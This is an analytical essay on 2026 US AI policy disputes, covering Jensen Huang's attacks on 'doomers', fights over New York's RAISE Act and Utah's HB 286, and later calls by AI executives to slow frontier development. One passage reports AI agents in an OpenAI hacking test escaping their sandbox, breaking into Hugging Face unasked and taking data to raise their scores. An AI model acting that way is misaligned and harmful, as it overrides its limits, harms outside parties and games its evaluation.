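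Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its ban on new state duties exempts rules that protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### January: the "doomer narrative"

Jensen Huang talked about AI risk in several interviews during these months, but he did not name a bill in any of the remarks quoted here.

In January 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the investors Elad Gil and Sarah Guo, on their podcast No Priors, that "very well respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", which he also called a "science fiction narrative". According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*, he asked why such people were describing a dystopian future to governments and whether they wanted "to create regulations to suffocate startups". Gil asked if he meant regulatory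 capture, and Huang said he didn't know.

He sounded surer elsewhere in the interview. TechSpot reports that he said no company should ask governments for more AI regulation, and that the intentions of those who do are "clearly deeply conflicted" because "obviously they're advocating for themselves". His only evidence was that they are companies with chief executives. That is a good reason to read their proposals carefully, but it applies equally to Nvidia, which had lobbied against limits on chip exports. It also doesn't apply to everyone he was criticising. 80 Level's *NVIDIA CEO Doesn't Want "Well-Respected People" to Criticize AI* quotes him complaining about "PhDs of this and CEOs of that", and many of the PhDs have no company.

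His remark about start-ups doesn't fit the new safety laws in California and New York, whose revenue thresholds exempt small companies from the heavier requirements. It fits Colorado's discrimination law better, but nobody had promoted that law with stories about the end of the world.

Huang also argued that a product is safe first of all when it "works as advertised", according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CEO Says You Shouldn't Talk Bad About AI*. He said people should worry about whether a car works as advertised before they worry that somebody will use it as a missile. He added that since the calls two years earlier to slow the industry down, developers had "solved" grounding, meaning that they had tied a model's answers to reliable sources, and had solved reasoning too.

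"Solved" is too strong, since models still make things up, but they had improved. His argument also works for many ordinary failures, such as misreading a prescription, where a model is dangerous because it performs badly. It doesn't work for misuse, because a model that gives a terrorist correct instructions for growing a pathogen is performing well, and improving it would increase the danger. The safety bills are mostly about cases like this.

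Despite the labels he used, he conceded that doomers say "a lot of very sensible things" and that it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either side. Legislators would have learned more if he had said which things were sensible.

### April: the "God complex"

In March, at Nvidia's annual conference, Huang told reporters that "warning people is one thing, scaring people is a completely different thing", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we don't need to fear AI*. He is right that the two differ, but he didn't say how to tell them apart. One test might be whether listeners can check the claim. Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast about entry-level office jobs would pass, since it includes a number and a deadline.

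Huang attacked that forecast at the end of April on the podcast of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. The National (2026) reported that he paraphrased Amodei's prediction without naming Amodei. He said such comments come from "people who are like me, CEOs", who, when they get the job, "adopt a God complex, and before you know it you know everything".

This is abuse in Walton's sense, though Huang softened it by including himself. He was now accusing the speakers of arrogance, whereas in January he had accused them of selfishness. In *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, Ma (2026) reports that Huang thought the people who warn of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful. A person can be both well-meaning and selfish, but Huang's only evidence for either fault was that the speakers were CEOs.

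He called it "ridiculous" to frighten people with talk of an existential threat, the destruction of democracy or the loss of half of entry-level jobs, but he also said it was important to advocate guard rails. Most of his argument was about jobs, and he made several checkable claims about them.

His best example was radiology. About ten years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* notes that AI is now used in nearly every part of the field and that radiologists are still in short supply. Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis, which is only part of the job. Huang concludes that people confuse the tasks in a job with its purpose. An engineer's task may be to write code, but the purpose is to solve problems. The example is a good reason to distrust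 confident forecasts about whole occupations, even from great scientists. But Hinton was not a chief executive, so his mistake doesn't support the theory of the God complex.

Huang also said that pessimists assume the world needs a fixed amount of code, perhaps a billion lines a day, when it really needs a trillion. Ma connects this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use more of it in total, as Britain did with coal after steam engines improved. Whether this saves jobs depends on how much demand for code grows and how much more each engineer can produce. If demand rises a thousandfold, as Huang expects, companies will need the same number of engineers if AI makes each one a thousand times as productive, and half as many if it makes each one two thousand times as productive. Huang gave a figure for demand but not for productivity.

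Ma reports data from the job site Indeed that showed growing demand for software engineers, which supports Huang for now. But the data cover engineers of all ages, while Amodei's forecast was about early-career workers, and a company can hire fewer graduates while increasing its hiring of experienced engineers.

Huang was right that a false warning can do harm. He said it would be "hurtful" if one persuaded students not to become engineers and the country then needed more of them. False reassurance can also harm students, if they spend four years training for jobs that no longer exist when they graduate.

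### June and July: specific risks and "complete nonsense"

In an Associated Press interview in June, Huang accepted that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards, and said officials should be "very specific about the risk" before they set export controls (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). This is a sensible demand, and the draft of the Great American AI Act, published 12 days earlier, largely met it for safety law. The draft defined catastrophic risk with figures for casualties and damage, much as the FRONTIER Act later did.

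Huang also compared AI to cars, which people blamed for killing children until society learned to build sidewalks and crosswalks and to keep children from playing in the street. The comparison supports his view that people adapt. He wasn't arguing against regulation in June, and the history of the car would be an odd argument against it, because governments built the crosswalks and also introduced driving licences and crash standards.

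He was much blunter in July, speaking to the news site Axios at the opening of a factory in Fort Worth, Texas. He called it "complete nonsense" that AI would be "the end of humanity" or would "destroy half of the American jobs". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports that he warned policymakers against "science fiction", asked them to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and urged them not to restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that had not materialised.

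Unlike Garry Tan's 2024 joke about effective altruism, these are claims about the risk itself, but they are weak. Amodei had predicted the loss of half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs, a small share of American jobs, so Huang was dismissing a much larger claim than Amodei had made. Huang could fairly have said that extinction is unlikely or that nobody has shown how it would happen. By calling it "nonsense", he implied that no competent person could believe in it, but many of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey took the possibility seriously. He had come closer to an argument in January, when he said that no researcher had "any reasonable ability" to create a "God AI" that understood everything supremely well. That is relevant to the most extreme forecasts, but a much more limited model could kill more than 50 people, enough to count as a catastrophe in the draft bill.

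His advice about scenarios that have not materialised would be reasonable for harms that legislators can repair afterwards, but for catastrophes it means waiting for the first one. Some milder scenarios were happening, as the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer showed.

Huang also told Axios that "some of the companies" hoped for "regulations to their advantage". He didn't name a company or a regulation, which made the accusation hard to check or answer. Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were the obvious candidates and that Nvidia is a major supplier and partner to both.

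### Does fear make AI less safe?

The argument behind all these labels deserves an answer, whoever makes it. Huang said in January that when "90% of the messaging" is about doom, it scares people away from investments that would make AI "safer, more functional, more productive, and more useful to society". In July he said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. If he is right, the people who warn about AI are making the outcome worse by their own standards.

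The argument requires that warnings reduce investment or adoption, and that companies would have spent some of the lost money on safety. This loss would also have to be larger than any gain in safety from the warnings, which might, for instance, persuade companies to test their models more carefully.

He gave no evidence for the 90 per cent, and the evidence on investment was against him. In his December order Trump boasted of "trillions of dollars of investments" in AI. By June, Boak reported, Nvidia was worth roughly $5 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic could each pass $1 trillion once their shares traded publicly, although the leaders of both had warned about catastrophe for years. His argument is stronger on adoption, because a nervous hospital may put off buying a tool that would help its patients. Boak also describes growing public opposition to data centres, but many people object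 because of electricity bills, and calming fears about extinction would not change that.

More investment can make AI more reliable, since developers have used it to reduce errors. It also pays for more capable models, whose misuse the safety bills address. Huang would need to show that safety improves faster than the dangers grow. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* complained that he did not explain how more spending on AI infrastructure makes anyone safer, beyond suggesting that more is better.

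Nvidia earns more when companies buy more chips and governments restrict them less, so Huang had a large financial interest in persuading people not to worry. In July, he warned Washington against overreacting while it was deciding how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, a decision that could affect Nvidia's sales. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had just said that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had probably used Nvidia chips to train one of these models, and the Commerce Department was investigating possible breaches of the export rules.

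Gizmodo conceded that regulatory capture is a real risk and that AI companies use talk of danger as marketing, but it also saw an "ulterior motive" in Huang's position, "padding his bottom line". 80 Level, a site for game developers, directed Huang's questions about intentions at Nvidia and wondered, without evidence, whether it was about to sign a deal with the government. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, was fairer. He told Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) in September that Huang was "talking his own book", meaning promoting his own investments, but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Amodei could likewise be promoting his own investments and be genuinely pessimistic or worried about technology.

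### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act could direct their attacks at Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote it with Andrew Gounardes and who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had a master's degree in computer science and had worked at the data company Palantir.

The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 than the one Hochul signed. It would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its largest fines were ten times higher. On X, Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it a stupid state bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic also had reservations and worried about smaller companies, which suggests that concern about the text was not limited to people who disliked its supporters. Bores replied that he had designed the bill to exempt small companies. Hochul then negotiated a text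 closer to SB 53. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, even Sacks spoke well of her for reducing the differences between states.

In November 2025, while those negotiations were still open, the super PAC Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the RAISE Act an example of uninformed and bureaucratic state lawmaking that would slow American progress and help China win the AI race.

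The complaint about a patchwork was fair in November, when the New York bill still differed a good deal from California's law, but it lost much of its force in December. To support their claim about China, Moffatt and Vlasto needed to explain how much the law would delay a company, and they did not. "Uninformed" is only a label, and a strange one for a former data scientist who could read the technical papers. Bores answered by thanking his opponents for being so straightforward. He said he simply forwarded their threats to his constituents, who could see that the industry was spending millions against him because he wanted basic guardrails. This reply also relied on motives, but he had evidence of his opponents' motives, because Leading the Future had given the bill as its reason for opposing him.

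Early in 2026, a group affiliated with the super PAC attacked Bores over Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores said he had left the company because of that work. The attack was awkward for the super PAC, whose backers included Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It made sense as campaigning, because Democratic primary voters in Manhattan were more likely to care about deportations than about frontier models. But it had nothing to do with AI safety, so voters who saw the advertisements learned nothing about the law that had made Bores a target.

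### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, does not easily fit Sacks's 2025 description of AI safety policy as the product of a network of effective altruists, former Biden officials and Anthropic. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican state representative who used to manage sales teams at Google and Workday. He told KUER, Utah's public radio station, that he wrote the bill because of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

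HB 286 resembled SB 53. It would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Fiefia added a duty to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that have a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably use. Model Republic notes that he also included a way to accept federal incident reports in place of Utah's, which addresses part of Sacks's complaint about 50 reporting systems.

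In a one-sentence memo to the Utah Senate's majority leader on 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that White House officials had talked to Fiefia several times but had never proposed changes that would make the bill acceptable.

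"Unfixable" is a label for a bill instead of a person, but it works in a similar way, since it implies that the sponsor has no reason to offer amendments. The first of the four questions is enough to reject the label, because the memo contains no claim about what the bill would do. The administration's general case against state laws, made in the December order, has some force against a bill that would have created another state office to report to, but it doesn't explain why no amendment could help. Michael McKell, a Republican state senator, said that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when a reporter asked. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, replied that Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, which Toscano thought a far greater risk to national security. This charge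 of inconsistency is about Sacks's reasons, if national security was one of them, and not about the bill.

A White House official later said that the administration "fully supports child safety" and had never told a state that it could not protect children. This is technically consistent with the memo, because the December order exempted child safety laws from the planned federal override and HB 286 also dealt with catastrophic risk. But if the catastrophic-risk provisions had been the only problem, the officials could have asked Fiefia to cut them.

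The bill's supporters used labels too. The Child First Policy Center, a Utah group, paid for billboards to tell Sacks to stay away, and its policy director, Melissa McKay, called him an "unelected Silicon Valley adviser", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). "Unelected" describes every White House adviser, and the memo did not come from Sacks's office. Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation accused Sacks of "giving amnesty to Big Tech". Fiefia was more polite, thanking the White House for its engagement and saying he hoped to find common ground.

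HB 286 died in March. McKay told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026) that the memo had created enough confusion to doom it. She may be right, though KUER reported that the bill had stalled at the beginning of February, before the memo. The officials were already phoning Fiefia by then, so the timing doesn't rule out their influence. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed an AI bill that passed the state Senate, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

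More than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March to say that state AI laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles". MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter. A former Democratic congressman runs the group, so someone who believes in Sacks's network could see the letter as its work. An advocacy group can find signatories and draft the text, but it would struggle to get 50 elected Republicans to disagree publicly with a president of their own party unless they already disagreed with him. Michigan Public cites a Vanderbilt University poll in which more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI, so the legislators were not at odds with their voters.

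The argument about one faction is therefore wrong as a general description of the people who want these laws, though it may describe some of the groups that lobby for them. In Fiefia's case it was also wrong as a prediction. Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in April that he was running for the state Senate on a pledge to tackle AI. On 23 June he beat a sitting Republican senator in the primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

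## August to December 2026: company leaders ask for a slowdown and are accused in turn

In July 2026 OpenAI tested a group of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in a sandbox (a closed computer environment). According to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*, the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They guessed that the AI company Hugging Face might hold material related to the test and, without being asked to, broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. That same month Jensen Huang told Washington not to regulate on the basis of scenarios that had not materialised.

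On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, explaining that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for the ability to slow down, and not yet for a slowdown.

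Dario Amodei spent part of August arguing with David Sacks over a "DMV for AI". On 12 September he went further than the employees had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was now speeding up the work of building its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

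He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that the pause people had called for in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how dangerous AI behaves.

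Sam Altman agreed within a day or so and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. All four men had warned about AI before, and three of them had signed the 2023 extinction statement. In 2023 most of them had asked for rules on future systems, but now they wanted their own industry to slow down. Marc Andreessen's description of a California cult with a few misguided experts had never fitted the heads of large companies very well. Critics in September mostly used the other half of his theory, about "bootleggers" who support regulation because they would profit from it.

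### Executives and investors

Sacks was by now both an investor and an adviser to Trump. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, a New York Times report by Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac, quotes him as writing, "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic." He was right that the motive was mixed, and a plan that protects its proposer's market position deserves scrutiny. But Amodei had pointed out this protection himself, writing in his essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

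Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) was to agree not to build it. Demanding a "preferred regulatory framework" in return, he said, would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". Blackmail involves threatening harm unless someone meets a demand, and Amodei did not threaten to build faster if Congress refused him. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever anyone else did. But he intended to go on building in either case, while describing the result as possibly catastrophic. Someone told that Anthropic would continue unless others helped it to stop could fairly feel some pressure.

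Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was more exact, calling the large laboratories "a cartel by any other name" that wanted to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce, and Amodei's second step would have competitors agree on limits. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez had his own reasons to object, but anyone can check his description against the essay.

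The venture capitalist Bill Gurley objected to the evaluators Amodei had mentioned, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that test AI systems. Critics thought both had too many ties to Anthropic. "It can't be anyone they know," Gurley said of future regulators. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everyone with the necessary skills. Congress could address much of his concern by barring evaluators who have recently worked for the companies.

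Huang gave a different explanation at a San Francisco conference shortly before the essay came out. He said the laboratories were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Companies do sell against fears they have encouraged, but Huang and Isaac quote no evidence from him that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack led to a Senate investigation of the company. When markets opened on the Monday after the essay, stocks slipped at the prospect of slower spending on chips and data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). Huang's own company therefore had something to lose if people took the warnings seriously.

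Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked and Nvidia had just agreed to buy, was more restrained. He said that safety would not "be solved behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs". He did not deny that there was a safety problem, but objected to who would solve it.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft took much the same view. He supported independent auditors and wanted ways of making the proposals "more than just talk", but added that a handful of organisations must not control AI and that its benefits should spread across countries and companies. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and sells access to many companies' models, so both positions suit its business. They are also compatible, since a legislator could require audits and bar the audited companies from choosing the auditors.

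Mark Zuckerberg had set out Meta's position on 28 July, the day the employees published their petition. According to Axios, he presented "personal superintelligence", which everyone could use, as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. His argument is about where the danger lies and does not label anyone. It addresses the fear of concentrated power better than the Hugging Face attack. Wider access would have given defenders better tools, but limited access did not cause the agents' escape.

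### The comparison with AT&T

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that AT&T "sought regulation to eliminate their competitors in 1913" and got a 70-year monopoly. The National reported the remark in September. Chilson is neither an AI executive nor an elected politician, and he supports his charge with a historical example.

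Chilson is right about where the policy led, but not quite right about 1913. AT&T was facing an antitrust case that year, and it promised the Justice Department that it would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without permission. On paper these terms restrained AT&T, but its president, Theodore Vail, had argued for years that regulation should replace competition in telephones. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone company mergers from antitrust law, and AT&T's monopoly lasted until 1984.

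Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, who has studied antitrust policy for decades, told The National that Chilson's comparison with AT&T was not quite accurate. Unlike AT&T's arrangement, a safety test doesn't give the company that passes it a territory, a fixed price or a promise that nobody else may enter the market. The comparison applies better to Amodei's second step, because companies that want to agree on a speed limit may need the kind of antitrust exemption that Congress gave the telephone companies.

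MacCarthy supports compulsory testing before release and liability for harm, but he gave the best objection to the slowdown. He said limits on capability would make sense if improvements in capability had caused the problems, but "careless and negligent product and testing designs" had caused them. The July attack partly supports him, since OpenAI's sandbox had a hole. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that weaker agents would probably not have found the hole, and that better ones will find smaller holes. Both arguments may be right, in which case companies need to fix their sandboxes and need enough time to do it.

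### The politicians

Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. In the remark TechRadar quotes, he didn't say what harm he thought the companies' request concealed. In Paris in 2025, Vance had told governments to ask whom a company's proposed rules would serve, and he could have asked the same about the evaluators or the speed limits.

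Trump was much less cautious. On 14 September he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He later compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

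Unlike Sacks, Trump denied the danger outright, and he offered no evidence that the companies had invented it. In Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he boasts that his administration had already stopped Amodei, who he says was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel", from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. If the dangers are a hoax, it is hard to see what there was to stop. His one argument in the post was that the government already has a great deal of criminal and regulatory power over the companies. That is true, and the government had used some of that power against Anthropic's models in June. But officials can use it only after they learn of a problem, and the evaluators' job is to find problems early.

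Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Chilson would answer that they call for regulation when it won't bankrupt them. The two charges cannot both be right about the same rules, because a law that bankrupted the large laboratories could not give them a monopoly.

Trump thought that the campaign against AI pleased China, but the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's slowdown proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither claim is evidence about whether a group of agents could take over the internet.

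By the end of the month, the administration's actions had become less consistent with the word "hoax". Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei wrote in November that the steps in the accord were similar to those he advocated.

### Can one laboratory slow down alone?

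In their attacks, Sacks and Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, both made the serious argument that developers who want to slow down are, in Cornyn's words, "free to do so". TechRadar noted that the companies control their own research schedules and release dates, yet none had named a model it would delay or said whether pacing meant an extra week of testing or six months between model generations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same month as Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

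The usual reply is that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose there are two labs, and the invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each lab, counting both money and safety.

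| | B slows down | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A keeps going** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B slows down, A gets 10 by continuing and 8 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 2 by slowing. So A continues, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 8. Cornyn conceded most of this when he wrote in his next sentence that the companies' competitors wouldn't slow down. If he is right, the companies' freedom to slow down alone is worth much less than he implied.

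A laboratory that cares only about safety has a related problem, because slowing down alone reduces the total risk only slightly. If five laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9 per cent. If one laboratory halves its own risk by slowing down, the total falls to about 4.4 per cent, but if all five do, it falls to about 2.5 per cent. The reduction from one laboratory slowing down may be even smaller if its customers and researchers move to the other four.

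This reply doesn't excuse everything, because the smaller reduction is still a reduction. A company that believes its next model is unsafe has a reason to hold it back whatever its rivals do, just as an airline should ground a faulty plane even if other airlines fly theirs. Some of the slowing also requires fairly little sacrifice. TechRadar reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

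The dilemma is also weaker when there are few players and they can watch each other. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier, and their chief executives had agreed in public. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If two companies promised each other this and let evaluators check, they might not need a regulator.

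Antitrust law might stop the companies from slowing down together, though. Lawfare's article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. Competitors who agree to delay their products are limiting supply, and American courts are suspicious of that even when the reason is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would lead to dangerous structures. So Sacks's claim that nothing was stopping the companies holds for one company acting alone, but may not hold for two acting together. Congress could fix this with a narrow exemption, without creating the agency he dislikes. Gomez would reply that a cartel would ask for the same exemption, so lawmakers would have to limit it to safety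 measures that outsiders can inspect.

Cornyn's mention of foreign adversaries raises a different problem. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, points out that people often claim both that China will overtake America if America slows and that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If the second claim is right, slowing the American laboratories might slow everybody, even without a treaty. This argument applies to Amodei, who wants controls on distillation because he thinks copying matters a good deal. But copying also lets a follower catch up with a leader who has slowed, even if the follower can't pass, so the lead would shrink. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei paired the slowdown with tighter limits on chips for that reason.

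The reply about coordination also explains why a company might ask for a law and still act before it gets one. Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. In November he said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called this an excellent commitment but found that the labs were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He thinks AI could well be catastrophic, so his complaint is that Anthropic is doing too little. That complaint is more useful than a charge of hypocrisy because outsiders can check whether the promise was kept.

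### Distrusting the speaker and believing the danger

On 14 September Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, published a response headed "don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously". In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, calls the executives "self-interested billionaires", says nobody can really trust their word, and uses a vulgar term for their belief that they should write the rules. She asks Congress for strict regulation, with advice from independent experts and affected communities, that would not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

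Greer's labels are as rude as anything Sacks wrote, but she draws a different conclusion from them. She treats the executives' interests as a reason to keep them away from the drafting, but not as evidence that AI is safe, which is how an accusation about motives ought to work. Her statement is weaker on the danger itself. She tells readers not to trust the people who are warning them, so she should give them other evidence, but she mostly says that the threat is "clear".

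Trump instead treated the company leaders' supposed bad motives as evidence that there was no danger. So did Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, who told TechRadar that the warnings could amount to a "marketing move" and that the threat was "fictional". He argued that talk of extinction distracts people from scams and intimidation that are already happening. Lawmakers should deal with those harms, but their existence doesn't make the threat of extinction fictional. Surfshark sells protection against online scams, so his argument about marketing would apply to him too.

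Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gave the evidence that Greer left out. Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written in favour of SB 1047, cited a second survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most had no company affiliation, and over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also listed people who had made sacrifices to leave AI companies and warn about them. Jacob Coxon, for instance, quit Anthropic in September and probably gave up equity worth millions of dollars.

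He then traced Amodei's views back to a 2013 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, when Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would coordinate with an international body like NATO. Amodei therefore did not invent the 2026 plan to protect Anthropic's lead, since Hedley had proposed roughly the same plan nine years earlier.

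Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". The evidence refutes the claim that the companies made up the danger, but it doesn't show that their proposals are free of self-interest. Someone can sincerely fear something for 13 years and still prefer the remedy that suits his company. Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer a survey about their worries. Alexander also makes a motive charge of his own when he mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, the only one of the three "godfathers" of modern AI who isn't alarmed, runs a $3 billion AI company.

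### Congress before and after the election

In September, lawmakers mostly sympathised with the warnings but did little about them. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson was deferring to the White House while Democrats pressed for a stronger response. Some lawmakers broke with their party's position, including Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had opened the investigation of OpenAI. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed things Congress had failed to do, such as passing a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI.

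Some Republican leaders were nevertheless negotiating AI legislation with Democrats. The partisan site Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 fight for the moratorium, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, and to let companies challenge the decision in federal court. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI product. Opponents of SB 1047 had used the term "kill switch" as an accusation against that bill two years earlier.

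On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at 259 or more seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Four days later, on the All-In podcast, Sacks said it was "100%" certain that Democrats would make a major push for AI legislation. He expected them to create a federal department that would have to approve every frontier model, and expected its regulators to use their approval to suppress "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought". He said the end result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

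The first part of the forecast was reasonable. Reuters reported that Democrats planned a wave of AI bills, and Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. But Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, were also negotiating a version of the power to block releases. Freedom Bunker also cites a July report that Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped plan a regulator that would vet models and answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

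Sacks's claim that testing would lead to censorship has less support. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, not by offensive opinions. He was thinking of the pandemic, when Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, later called that pressure "unacceptable and wrong". Still, his worry is fair, because an official who can delay a product worth billions could probably extract favours that no statute mentions.

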